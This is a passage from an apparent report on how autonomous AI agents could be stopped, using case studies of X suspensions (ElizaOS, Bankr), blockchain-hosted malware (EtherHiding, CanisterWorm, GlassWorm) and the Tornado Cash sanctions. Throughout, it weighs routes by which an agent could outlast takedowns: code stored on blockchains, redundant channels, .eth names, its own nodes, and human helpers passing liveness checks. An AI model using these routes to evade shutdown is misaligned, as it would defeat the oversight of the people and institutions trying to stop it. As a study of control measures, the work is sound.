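A suspension doesn't stop the program, because X neither hosts it nor pays its bills. In June 2025 X suspended Pump.fun, a website where people create memecoins, along with its founder and several trading services. According to The Block's *Pump.fun and founder Alon's accounts banned on X alongside other memecoin services*, Pump.fun's main platform stayed fully operational. Pump.fun's customers can go straight to its website, but an agent that meets its customers only on X would lose far more from a suspension.

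### ElizaOS's six months without X

Earlier that month X had suspended the accounts of ElizaOS, the agent framework behind ai16z, which had 149,000 followers, and its founder, Shaw Walters. In an update that week, ElizaOS (2025) attributed the suspension to violations of X's API policy, the rules for software that reads or posts on the site. Its developers moved their X plugin to a $200-a-month plan and kept working on a link to Farcaster, a much smaller social network, as a backup.

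In late August Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, sued X in San Francisco. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), the complaint alleged that X had pressed them to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month, 250 times the price of the $200 plan, and had suspended them without warning after they declined. It also alleged that X had used technical information obtained from them to launch copycat products. The complaint, as The Block quotes it, places the demand in the weeks before the suspension, while Law Commentary dates it to early 2025.

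The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* reports Walters's claim that, after the suspension, X asked for access to the framework and details of how it worked in return for restoring the accounts, then stopped replying. X's sister company xAI had released an AI companion, Ani, in July.

The two explanations for the suspension could both be true. ElizaOS's developers had little reason to invent a policy violation in their own update, so there probably was one. X could still have enforced the policy more strictly against a company whose product competed with its own. A platform with such commercial motives is an unreliable judge of which agents to remove, because it might suspend a harmless competitor and would have a reason to tolerate a harmful agent that paid $50,000 a month.

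The courts never decided whether X had acted lawfully. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that a California judge moved the case to Texas in October because X's terms of service specify where its users can sue. In late December the Texas court dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that Eliza Labs had asked for the dismissal, and MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that both sides had agreed to it. X restored both accounts at about the same time, which suggests a settlement, though neither side seems to have published any terms.

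Eliza Labs could at least hire lawyers and negotiate. An agent with no operator would struggle to do either, and a court probably would not let it sue in its own name.

### What the suspension cost

The best evidence of what an X account is worth comes from the day ElizaOS got its account back. MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025) reports that the project's token rose by more than 150% in 24 hours, to a total value of $48 million, which implies a value of about $19 million the day before. Traders may also have been reacting to the end of the lawsuit, and small tokens often jump on any news. Even so, Walters wrote "We almost died" on returning, and buyers evidently thought the project was worth much more with an audience.

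The suspension cannot explain most of the token's decline in value from $2.4 billion in January 2025 to about $100 million by late August, because other AI tokens and memecoins had fallen too. Eliza Labs said that its removal from X had damaged its customer relationships and growth, according to PYMNTS's *Musk's X Corp Hit With Antitrust Lawsuit From Startup Eliza Labs* (2025), which cites Reuters. The claim is plausible, but Eliza Labs was seeking damages and so had an incentive to make it.

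In April 2026, after the account had been restored, Walters announced that Eliza Labs was closing because the market had worsened, it had missed its revenue targets and its treasury was heading towards zero. ElizaOS (2026), which reported the announcement, also attributed the token's removal from the exchange Bitget to low trading volume. Neither explanation mentions X. Six months of lost publicity may have contributed to the missed targets, but nobody has shown how much.

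A second lawsuit led to the end of the token. In April, Burwick Law filed a class action on behalf of token holders, who alleged that the project had advertised a venture fund run by an independent AI agent although Walters and other insiders controlled it. Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight it. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the team settled in August by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds. Walters declared the token dead and began winding down the foundation behind it.

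The settlement did not resolve whether the agent ever ran the fund. The case is still relevant to stopping agents because there were people to sue, so ordinary litigation could take the project's remaining money, which X's suspension had not affected.

Neither the suspension nor the lawsuit stopped the software. The framework is free and Walters still develops it, so anyone can still run agents on it. In June, X suspended the accounts of the project and its founder, not those of every agent built with the framework. Nobody appears to have counted how many of those agents also lost their accounts.

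The price of API access may have affected more of these agents. The plan that ElizaOS adopted costs $200 a month, or about $6.67 a day. The OpenLife agent sami was earning $0.92 a day from its books, so it would have needed about seven times its sales to pay for posting. Software can avoid the fee by operating X through an ordinary browser, but X tries to detect and suspend such accounts.

### Bankr's suspension lasted hours

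X's suspension of Bankr, by contrast, lasted only hours, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025). X and the messaging service Telegram both suspended Bankr on 9 October 2025, hours after it had launched on Telegram. Its founder sent users to Bankr's own website, Farcaster, Coinbase's Base App and the messaging network XMTP. Supporters posted #FreeBankr and tagged X's managers. Telegram still had Bankr suspended the next day.

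X gave no reason for either decision. The protest may have helped, or X may have found a mistake on its own. ElizaOS also had many followers, but its suspension lasted six months. Someone who asks X to remove a harmful agent therefore can't count on the suspension lasting, especially if the agent is popular.

Bankr was also less exposed than ElizaOS because it already took orders through services other than X. Its users could still trade by opening a different app, so the suspension would mainly have made Bankr lose the customers who did not bother to switch.

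### An agent with nobody responsible for it

X's *Automation rules* allow a program to post helpful information or reply automatically to people who engage with it. If an AI writes the replies, X's *Developer Agreement* requires the developer to get approval first, and the AI may not impersonate a human. Any bot account that uses X's API must also make clear what it is and who is responsible for it. X's *About automated account labels* describes bots as accounts that other people on X create and manage.

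A self-sovereign agent has no responsible person to name. Omitting the name breaks X's rules, and so does inventing one, because it misleads readers. X can therefore suspend the agent without showing that it has harmed anyone, whereas courts and stablecoin issuers usually need a stronger reason to act. A supporter could volunteer as the responsible person, but then the police or a claimant would have someone to contact.

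X can also remove an account's posts from search results instead of suspending the account. This penalty is milder but may be harder for an agent to respond to. A suspended agent gets an error message when it tries to post, while an agent hidden from search can keep posting normally and may see only that fewer people reply.

### X's crackdown in 2026

During 2026 X made automated accounts much harder to run. In January it withdrew API access from apps that paid users to post, a practice that had encouraged AI-written spam. In February it blocked automated replies through the API unless the original poster had mentioned or quoted the account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). New agents could no longer use the API to find readers by replying to accounts with large followings.

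The same month, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that X might suspend any account that did not have a human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts. If an agent copies itself and X can tell that several accounts belong to the copies, it can remove them together.

Two waves of suspensions followed in the spring. The first, in March, was partly an accident. A new spam filter wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and Bier said X had restored 99% of them, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). The second began around 3 April and seems to have been deliberate. A few days later, Bier said X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026).

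That rate is less impressive than it sounds. X told the UK Parliament that it had suspended about 800 million accounts for spam and manipulation in 2024, according to Roboin's *[April 2026] A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026). Spread over the year, that comes to

800,000,000 ÷ 527,040 minutes ≈ 1,518 accounts a minute

or about seven times the rate in April 2026. X may have counted different things, for example by including accounts in the 2024 total that it blocked moments after somebody created them. Both figures are X's own, and neither reveals how many bots it missed.

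In July, X removed another 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. Bier said that most of them posted about AI to build a following and attract paid promotions. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* also reports his estimate that X now took 12 to 18 hours to counter a new method, while Twitter would have taken months.

One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. If every method had lasted 18 hours, the spammer could have posted for about 30 of roughly 180 days. The real figure was probably higher, since X has only recently started blocking methods this quickly. The spammer apparently still found it worthwhile to continue. An agent that could rewrite its own code, like the Level 4 agents that Qu and colleagues describe, might be just as persistent.

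But a new account starts without followers, and X forbids people to open one to get around a suspension. X may also suspend related accounts that it believes the same person runs. A suspension therefore does the most damage to a well-known agent, whose name and following took months to build, and very little to one that sends the same message from thousands of interchangeable accounts.

Bier has been less confident about cryptocurrency, which many of these agents depend on. Okoth (2026), in *80% of Crypto Is Bots*, quotes Bier as saying in April that no existing technology could fix spam replies to crypto accounts. X planned instead to lock accounts automatically when they posted about cryptocurrency for the first time. This could lock an agent's account just as it announced a token to pay its running costs.

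In October X added a check that is harder to automate. If its systems flag an account for unusual or automated-looking activity, X may require the user to pass a "liveness check" to show they are a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). An agent with a human helper could ask the helper to take the check, much as the OpenLife researchers opened accounts for their agents. The helper might struggle to take it if only the agent's own program can log in, as with tee_hee in its first week.

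### How often X gets it wrong

X does not appear to have published an error rate for its suspensions. The 99% that Bier gave for March covers only accounts that X had already recognised as mistakes, so it excludes any mistakes that X never noticed. Bier also did not say how many accounts the filter had caught. If it caught 100,000, for example, 1,000 people were still waiting.

Suspended users report widely different experiences. Search Engine Journal mentions a user who asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. PiunikaWeb describes others who complained that X had rejected their appeals instantly, or had emailed them that their accounts were restored when they were not. One said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months.

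X can risk more of these mistakes than a stablecoin issuer can, because a person who loses an X account usually has less at stake than a business with frozen stablecoins and, under X's terms, has to sue in a court of X's choosing. X can therefore suspend accounts on weaker evidence, which makes it faster than an issuer but also more likely to suspend people who merely look like bots.

### Where a suspended agent can go

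Other social networks divide control differently. The table lists audience sizes as orders of magnitude because the networks count users in different ways.

| Network | Who can delete an account | Who can hide it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | Hundreds of millions a month |
| Bluesky | Whoever runs the server that stores the account, usually the company Bluesky | Bluesky, in its own app | Millions a day |
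| Farcaster | Nobody, once the account is on the blockchain | The makers of each app | Tens of thousands a day |
| Nostr | Nobody, though each server can delete its copies of posts | Server operators and app makers | Tens of thousands a day |
| Moltbook | The site's owner | The site's owner | Mostly other agents |

Bluesky users can store their posts on their own servers, where the company cannot delete them. But nearly everyone reads Bluesky through the company's app, so an agent with its own server would still lose most of its readers if the company stopped showing its posts in the app.

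Farcaster protects an account better by recording who owns it on a blockchain and copying posts to many computers. A suspended agent could keep its name and list of followers. However, most Farcaster users rely on one app, and the company behind it can hide an account from them or mark it as spam.

Nostr comes closest to having no chokepoint. A user signs each post with a private key and sends it to several servers, called relays, which anyone can run. As with hosts on Akash, if one relay refuses the post, others can still accept it. App makers can still filter what their own users see.

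Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch. It is not a secure refuge for agents, because a central operator runs it and can remove any of them. At launch, a person also had to confirm ownership of each agent by posting on X, so an agent without a human owner could not properly join, and X had some influence over which agents could.

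An audience of agents is also less useful to an agent that needs money, because most agents have little to spend, as the earnings of OpenLife and iLands show. But an agent could still use Moltbook to influence other agents, for example by persuading them to buy a token or follow harmful instructions, and X would have no way to stop it.

Eliza Labs needed to show that X was a monopoly, so it argued in its lawsuit that neither Bluesky nor Meta's Threads had enough users to compete with X. That claim is doubtful for Threads, which already had hundreds of millions of users. But Threads belongs to one company, which could also remove an agent that moved there. For agents that sell tokens, it also matters where the buyers are. Okoth reports that a co-founder of Solana called X a "horrible website" but still the least bad option.

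There seem to be no published figures on what an agent lost by moving to another platform. ElizaOS is the closest to a test case. It was considering Farcaster as a backup from the first week, but six months later Walters said that working without X had been "really really hard".

The length of a suspension matters because an agent can lose money every day it lasts. For example, if an agent spends $15 a day and earns $20, of which $12 comes from customers on X, a suspension cuts its earnings to $8 and it loses $7 a day.

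| What happens next | Daily loss | How long $600 in savings lasts |
|---|---|---|
| It finds no new customers | $7.00 | 86 days |
| It wins back a tenth of the lost sales elsewhere | $5.80 | 103 days |
| It wins back 58% of the lost sales | About zero | Indefinitely |
| It cuts its costs by half and keeps its other customers | None | Indefinitely |

A suspension as short as Bankr's would cost this agent a few dollars. One as long as ElizaOS's would use up its savings about halfway through, unless it found new customers or cheaper ways to run. An agent whose only income comes from selling its own token would be worse off, since nearly all its buyers might be on X.

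## EtherHiding and blockchain names: taking down domains, hosting and stored code

When X suspended Pump.fun's account, customers could still go straight to its website. An agent with a website has the same fallback. But an address like example.com works only while several companies keep providing their parts of the service, and most of them accept complaints from anyone.

Some developers avoid these companies by putting names, pages and programs on blockchains and peer-to-peer networks, where no host can delete them. The best evidence of how well this works comes from malware that people control, since nobody appears to have seriously tried to remove an agent's stored code.

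### How a web address works and who can break it

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name into the numeric address of a computer. Opening a page takes five steps:

1. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider or to a company such as Google.
2. The resolver queries the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com, to find out which name servers hold the domain's records.
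3. Those name servers return the numeric address of the machine that hosts the page.
4. The machine sends a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that the machine's operator controls the domain.
5. The browser checks the certificate and its own list of dangerous sites, then loads the page.

The domain's owner deals mainly with a registrar, the company that sells domains and gives the registry the list of name servers. Laketic (2025), in *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows*, quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who gives GoDaddy as an example of a registrar, Verisign as an example of a registry, and Cloudflare and Google as examples of DNS providers.

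| Who refuses | Effect | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The domain stops working | Buy another domain elsewhere |
| Registry | The domain stops working, and changing registrar doesn't help | Buy a domain with a different ending |
| Hosting company | The page disappears but the name survives | Point the name to a new host |
| Certificate authority | Browsers warn that the connection isn't secure | Get a certificate from another authority |
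| Browser maker | Users of that browser see a warning | Ask for a review or change domain |

Losing the domain usually does the most damage, because customers' bookmarks and links from other sites all stop working.

Since April 2024, the standard contract between registrars and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, has required registrars to act promptly once they have usable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware, a botnet or a few related kinds of abuse. The contract doesn't set a deadline in hours. It also doesn't cover most of what a website might publish, so an agent that libelled people or promoted a worthless token would probably fall outside it. A registrar could still suspend the agent's domain under its own terms of service.

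ICANN can take months to remove a registrar that breaks its contract. ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) concerns a registrar called Netestate. ICANN sent it a breach notice on 11 February, gave it until 4 March to comply, and ended its accreditation on 17 April, 65 days after the breach notice. The breach may have had nothing to do with abuse, but a registrar that ignored abuse complaints could presumably keep operating for as long, and its customers' websites could stay online.

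### EtherHiding: code that no host can delete

EtherHiding is a technique for keeping malicious code, or directions to it, in a blockchain's records. Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025), in *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding*, trace it to September 2023 and a criminal group that Google calls UNC5142. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *New Group on the Block*, describe how the group's attacks worked:

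1. The attackers broke into poorly maintained websites and added a short script to their pages.
2. When somebody visited, the script ran in the visitor's browser and read data from a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that Binance launched.
3. The data led the browser to a page with a fake update or error message.
4. The page tried to persuade the visitor to run a command, which installed a program that steals passwords.

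By June 2025 Google had found about 14,000 web pages with the script. Reading a smart contract is free and leaves no transaction on the blockchain, so investigators could trace little from the reads themselves.

A contract's code is permanent, but its owner can change the data it stores if the code allows it. UNC5142 kept the address of its current fake page in a contract and paid between $0.25 and $1.50 for each change. If a hosting company removed the page, the attackers could redirect the hacked sites to a new page with one such change.

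Magee and colleagues list 28 addresses for these fake pages in April 2025, nearly all on Cloudflare Pages, a service for putting up websites quickly. Even if every address needed its own update at the highest price, the group would have spent $42 on redirections that month. Removing pages one at a time was therefore a poor way to stop the campaign, although each removal may have protected some visitors until the next update.

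A North Korean group adopted EtherHiding in February 2025. It posed as recruiters and gave programmers coding tests that contained malware. According to Kojusner and colleagues, the group changed one of its smart contracts more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per change, or roughly $30 altogether.

### The services the code was read through

Kojusner and colleagues conclude that these operations "are not unstoppable", because both groups read the blockchain through ordinary companies rather than connecting to it directly.

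UNC5142's design gave defenders a stable target. The script on the hacked pages contained the address of one contract, which rarely changed, and typically read it through a public node on a Binance domain. If that node's operator had refused requests for the contract, the script would have failed on every page that used the node until the attackers edited it on each hacked site. The refusal would have affected few innocent people, because the contract had no legitimate use. Magee and colleagues don't report whether anybody asked the operator to do this.

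Google contacted the companies that the North Korean group used for searchable copies of blockchain records. Some acted quickly, but several did not respond. Kojusner and colleagues don't name the companies or report how long those that acted took.

The malware queried several of these companies at once, so one that kept answering was enough. Suppose it queries three and each has a 70% chance of refusing when told about the abuse, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is

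0.7³ ≈ 34%

so the malware would keep working about two times in three, even though most companies cooperate.

A group could avoid these companies by running its own blockchain node, but Google had not seen either group do this. A node takes a long time to set up, needs a lot of storage and leaves traces that investigators can follow. A script in a visitor's browser could not run one. An agent with its own server and some savings could run one more easily, so refusals by RPC providers are probably less effective against agents than against this malware.

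Website owners could also remove the script, if they knew it was there. Employers could set their staff's browsers to block dangerous downloads. Researchers labelled a contract as malicious on a public website for browsing the blockchain. The label only warned people who looked the contract up, and scripts could still read the contract.

UNC5142 last updated its contracts on 23 July 2025, and Google had seen no further activity from the group when it published its findings in October. Nobody has explained why the group stopped, so its inactivity is weak evidence that any countermeasure worked. Others still use blockchains in similar ways. Navarrete, Ruppa and Zhang (2026) analysed one program that does so, Aeternum, in August.

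### CanisterWorm: who closed the canister

In March 2026 TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the LiteLLM tampering, tried a different blockchain, the Internet Computer. Its programs, called canisters, can be larger than those on most blockchains and can serve web pages directly. TeamPCP's canister was unreachable within about two days, although KrebsOnSecurity (2026) wrote that canisters remain reachable for as long as their operators pay the fees.

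Eriksen (2026) found the group's worm on the evening of Friday 20 March, as described in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*. It had infected at least 47 packages in npm, a public library of reusable code. About every 50 minutes, each infected computer contacted the canister, which returned the web address of a program to download and run. If the address was a YouTube link, the computer downloaded nothing. The attackers could therefore start or stop downloads on every infected computer by changing that address.

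Over the weekend they briefly used it to distribute a program designed to wipe computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity there was no reliable way to tell whether the program had destroyed anything.

On Sunday night the canister stopped responding. Creative Collaboration's *Self-propagating malware poisons open source software and wipes Iran-based machines* (2026) quotes Eriksen's comment that it "wasn't as reliable/untouchable as they expected". Accounts of the cause differ:

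- VPN Central's *CanisterWorm is hitting Docker, Kubernetes, and Redis to spread and steal secrets* reports that, according to the security company Wiz, the canister became unavailable because of a policy violation.
- Tom's Hardware's *CanisterWorm malware wipes Iranian machines for no apparent reason* suggests that the attackers had probably disarmed it themselves, since removing it from the network would have required a vote with a high threshold.

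Both may be right. The attackers had been switching the canister on and off all weekend, and somebody else could have blocked it later. The most likely candidate is the DFINITY Foundation, whose bridge Circle froze the next day. The worm reached its canister through icp0.io, a web domain that DFINITY runs. DFINITY's *Code of Conduct icp0.io (ic0.app) Boundary Nodes* lets the foundation stop serving any canister through that domain at its sole discretion. Visitors then see a notice that the content broke its policy, which matches Wiz's explanation.

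If DFINITY did block the canister, it could have done so without deleting it. Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes* explains that the foundation's filter applies only to its own web gateway. Anybody can run another gateway with different rules, and software written for the Internet Computer can bypass gateways altogether. The network's token holders would have to vote to delete the canister.

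The filter was enough here because the worm's code contained DFINITY's domain. Infected computers could have switched to another gateway only with new instructions, which came from the canister. But they checked the canister every 50 minutes, so each computer infected on Friday evening could have contacted it nearly 60 times before Sunday night.

Losing the canister didn't stop the group. KrebsOnSecurity reports that on Monday it tampered with another security tool for about four hours.

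DFINITY's filter would be a convenient chokepoint against an agent that had its website in a canister. Anyone can report a site, and DFINITY's *I came across a malicious website or scam on the Internet Computer* promises an investigation without mentioning a court order. Blocking one canister doesn't affect the others. DFINITY gives no warning, since it usually can't tell who controls a canister. An appeal has to include the controller's full name and contact details, which an agent with no operator couldn't supply. But the agent's program would keep running after a block and could still reach anyone who used another gateway.

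### Cutting four channels at once

The malware GlassWorm could receive orders through the Solana blockchain, Google Calendar, the file-sharing network BitTorrent and ordinary rented servers, according to SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted*. After more than six months of GlassWorm attacks, the security company CrowdStrike cut off all four channels at the same time, with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malicious networks.

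The timing mattered because any working channel could have directed infected computers to replacements for the others. If defenders had kept each of the four channels offline 80% of the time, but at unrelated times, at least one would still have been working 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

Nobody can delete a Solana transaction, so CrowdStrike and its partners presumably interfered with something between the infected machines and the blockchain. Their success depended on several organisations preparing together and keeping the plan secret. Stopping an agent that has several ways to reach its customers or its backups would require similar planning, and few agents are likely to seem worth the effort.

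### Names and files meant to resist seizure

A website's owner can also use a blockchain or a peer-to-peer network in place of a registrar or hosting company. Three systems are common:

- **Ethereum Name Service (ENS)** records names ending in .eth on the Ethereum blockchain. A name can point to a wallet or to a website's files. No registrar can cancel it, but it expires if nobody pays the renewal fee.
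- **IPFS** is a network for sharing files. A file's address is a hash of its contents, so any computer with a copy can supply it, and the reader's software can check that nobody has altered it. The file disappears if everyone stops keeping a copy.
- **Arweave** charges once for storage that is supposed to be permanent. Many independent operators keep the files, and each can refuse to store particular ones.

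Most browsers cannot open any of these directly, so people usually go through a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches the content for them. The gateway's registrar, hosting company and operator can each refuse service.

| System | What ends the record | A common gateway | Who can block one item there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Nobody renews the name | eth.limo | Its operators |
| IPFS | Nobody keeps a copy | ipfs.io, dweb.link | Protocol Labs and the IPFS Foundation |
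| Arweave | Every storage operator drops the file | arweave.net | Its operators |
| Internet Computer | Fees run out, or token holders vote to remove it | icp0.io | DFINITY |

IPFS gateways can block files using a shared list called *Bad Bits*, which contains addresses that people have reported for malware, copyright infringement and other violations. Protocol Labs, the company that created IPFS, stores each address as a hash so that the list cannot easily serve as a directory of the banned files. The company applies the list to ipfs.io and dweb.link, and other gateway operators can choose whether to use it. *Blocklist governance*, a proposal for a better system, says Bad Bits is probably the main blocklist of its kind and warns that operators who fail to block illegal material may face fines or prison.

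A blocklist of hashes works best against material that people want to share unchanged, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a new address. If an agent edited its website every day, the address would change each time, so blocking yesterday's version would achieve little. A gateway could do better by blocking the agent's ENS name, which stays the same.

The files may be on fewer computers than one would expect of a decentralised network. Two computers held more than 60% of the distinct blocklisted items that researchers found on IPFS. But other computers often had copies, so disconnecting those two would not have removed most of the material. Blocklisted files may also be more concentrated than IPFS files in general. The network outside the gateways filtered very little.

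Companies that run gateways have also blocked access to particular blockchain addresses. According to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Blocks Abusive Content on its Ethereum Gateway*, Cloudflare did so to comply with US sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash, while arguing that sanctions on software raised serious legal questions.

### eth.link and eth.limo

The gateway to .eth sites has failed twice for reasons unrelated to the sites' content. In 2022 the domain of the main gateway, eth.link, expired because the only person who could renew it, the Ethereum developer Virgil Griffith, was in prison. Its registrar, GoDaddy, let it pass to a new owner, and the organisation behind ENS had to go to court to recover it.

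eth.limo later became the usual gateway. It gives access to about two million .eth sites, according to ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026). On 17 April 2026 an attacker took control of the domain by impersonating one of its staff to its registrar, EasyDNS. eth.limo (2026) published a timeline, in US Eastern time:

- At 7:07 pm the attacker got into the EasyDNS account.
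- At 2:23 am the attacker replaced the domain's name servers, and automatic alerts woke the team.
- At 3:57 am the attacker switched to another set of name servers.
- At 7:49 am EasyDNS gave the team its account back and reversed the changes.

The false records were in place for nearly five and a half hours. eth.limo knows of no user who was harmed, mainly because it had signed its DNS records. The .limo registry holds a fingerprint of the signing key, and the attacker didn't have the key. Resolvers that check signatures therefore returned an error instead of sending users to the attacker's site.

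The signatures probably also kept the attacker from getting a certificate. The rule requiring certificate authorities to check signed DNS records before issuing a certificate took effect on 15 March 2026, only about a month before the attack. Luck also played a part, because the attacker could have replaced the fingerprint as well but forgot to, as Bortzmeyer (2026) points out in *Hijacking of eth.limo*.

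The attack never endangered the .eth names, since they are stored on Ethereum. Vitalik Buterin directed readers to an IPFS copy of his site during the attack. But anyone who knew only a site's eth.limo address saw an error or a warning instead of the site. The thief caused this by deceiving a registrar's staff, and a court could get the same result by sending the registrar an order.

Such an order would be very hard to justify against one agent, because it would cut off about two million other sites. The gateway's operators could block a single name, which makes them the better target for a complaint. If they refused, a court would have to either leave the agent reachable through the gateway or cut off everyone else who uses it.

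### Which agents need an address

An agent that sells things to the public through a website is exposed to all of these companies. Replacing lost domains may cost it more than it earns. If a new domain costs $10 and registrars suspend one a week, the agent pays about $1.43 a day for domains. That is more than the $0.92 a day that sami earned from its books, even before counting sales lost because customers can't find the new address. Automatons bought their domains through Conway, which could presumably have cut them off sooner than a registrar would.

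A .eth name would let such an agent keep the same name through any number of suspensions, though most of its customers would still need a gateway. But an agent that sells data to other agents could lose its domain and keep much of its business, because programs can read an ENS record or use a numeric address as easily as a domain, and browser warnings don't affect them.

An agent that only calls other services doesn't need an address where others can reach it, so taking down domains is useless against it. A trading agent, for example, sends requests to a model, a blockchain and perhaps an exchange. An RPC provider could refuse the agent's requests, but would first have to recognise them.

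EtherHiding also shows that an agent could keep a copy of its program on a blockchain, where nobody can delete it. The copy would be harmless until a computer fetched and ran it, just as the code in UNC5142's contracts needed the browsers of people visiting hacked websites to run it. Switching off the agent's last server would therefore stop it, at least until a supporter or an automatic process rented a new machine. The restarted agent would also need its wallet key, which it couldn't safely store on a public blockchain without encrypting it.

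## Tornado Cash: many chokepoints used at once

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, mainly on Ethereum, that run entirely on the blockchain, unlike the code that attackers store through EtherHiding. It is a mixer, not an AI agent, and makes no decisions, but it is the best-documented case of a government trying to stop software that its makers could not switch off. After the United States imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, companies at several layers refused to serve it, and economists and computer scientists have since measured the effect.

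### How the mixer works and why nobody can change it

Tornado Cash hides the connection between payer and recipient by pooling identical deposits. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, to a pool's contract along with a hash of a secret number. To withdraw the money later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the recorded hashes without revealing which one. The contract then pays 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 people have money in the pool, any of them could have made the withdrawal.

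The new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's fee, and sending it some from an old address could reveal who the user is. A relayer can instead submit the withdrawal and pay the fee, keeping a small part of the money in return. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) gives an example in which the relayer keeps 0.02 ether and the user gets 0.98.

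In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the pools and published the code for the website. After that, nobody could interfere with the pools without changing Ethereum itself, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on other parts of the project. In May 2023 an attacker took control of the voting and the token's price fell by 40%, but the attacker could not use the votes to change the pools.

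### What users lost after the sanctions

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its list, along with its website and the addresses of its contracts. OFAC alleged that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Users then lost several services:

| What users lost | When | Did the law require it? | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
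| The official website | August 2022 | Probably, since OFAC had listed it | Command-line software, from the next day |
| The code and developers' accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | August 2022, with the code back in September | Not for the code | Existing copies of the code |
| RPC access through large providers such as Infura and Alchemy | August 2022 | Probably, for US companies | Another provider, immediately |
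| USDC in the mixer's contracts | 8 August 2022 | Circle, a US company, acted as if it did | Nothing for the frozen tokens, but the ether pools still worked |
| Some relayers | From August 2022 | Yes, for relayers in the US | Other relayers, or a direct withdrawal with less privacy |
| Space in some builders' blocks | From August 2022 | Disputed | Other builders, usually within seconds |

Some users quickly found ways to deposit without the official website, which must have taken some technical skill or help. Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $63 million, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). None of the studies here measured how many relayers left.

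The sanctions prohibited people and companies in the United States from dealing with the mixer, but they did not bind most foreigners. Some companies went further than the law required. GitHub, for example, took down the code, although OFAC later explained that the sanctions covered only the copies that the Tornado Cash organisation had put on blockchains.

Other companies turned away people who had done nothing wrong. In the first 48 hours, somebody used the mixer to send small amounts of ether to well-known people and companies that had not asked for it. Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* that 12 ether was enough to contaminate addresses holding at least 9 million. Services that classed every address as either clean or tainted, such as Aave's website, then blocked some of the recipients. A list of addresses that had received money from a harmful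 agent would have the same weakness.

### Builders that left the transactions out

A transaction takes effect only when it enters a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Since September 2022, specialised companies called builders have assembled most blocks. Relays pass the finished blocks to a proposer, a participant that Ethereum randomly chooses to add the next block. Builders, relays and proposers can each avoid blocks that contain transactions from a sanctioned address.

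Some block producers began excluding Tornado Cash transactions straight away. Ethermine, then one of the largest, went from making 203 blocks a day that contained them to about 21 after the sanctions. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that companies excluding Tornado Cash handled 46% of all blocks between mid-September and mid-November 2022. *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* (Haig) gives a slightly higher share for October.

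*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) reports that every relay that promised to follow the sanctions let some forbidden transactions through its filters, mainly on days when OFAC updated its list.

Exclusion slowed Tornado Cash transactions but did not stop them. Wahrstätter and colleagues recorded when each of 316.5 million transactions first reached an Ethereum node they had set up. They compared Tornado Cash transactions with others that entered the same blocks and paid similar fees. In November 2022, the Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 29.3 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds for the others.

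A simple estimate shows why the delay was so short. If a share p of blocks excludes a transaction, and the rest come at random, the average wait is roughly

12 ÷ (1 − p) seconds

At 46% the wait is 22 seconds, and even at 99% it is only 20 minutes. An agent paying for its server could easily wait that long, but a trading agent might lose money if prices moved in the meantime.

Later, very few builders were willing to include the mixer's transactions. In August 2023 a US court upheld the sanctions, and Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including these transactions towards the end of that month. Of the transactions that large builders still included, nearly all went through one company, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of blocks. If Titan had been the only way in, the formula gives an average wait of just under two minutes. The service would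 still have worked, but it could have lost its last large builder if Titan had also refused.

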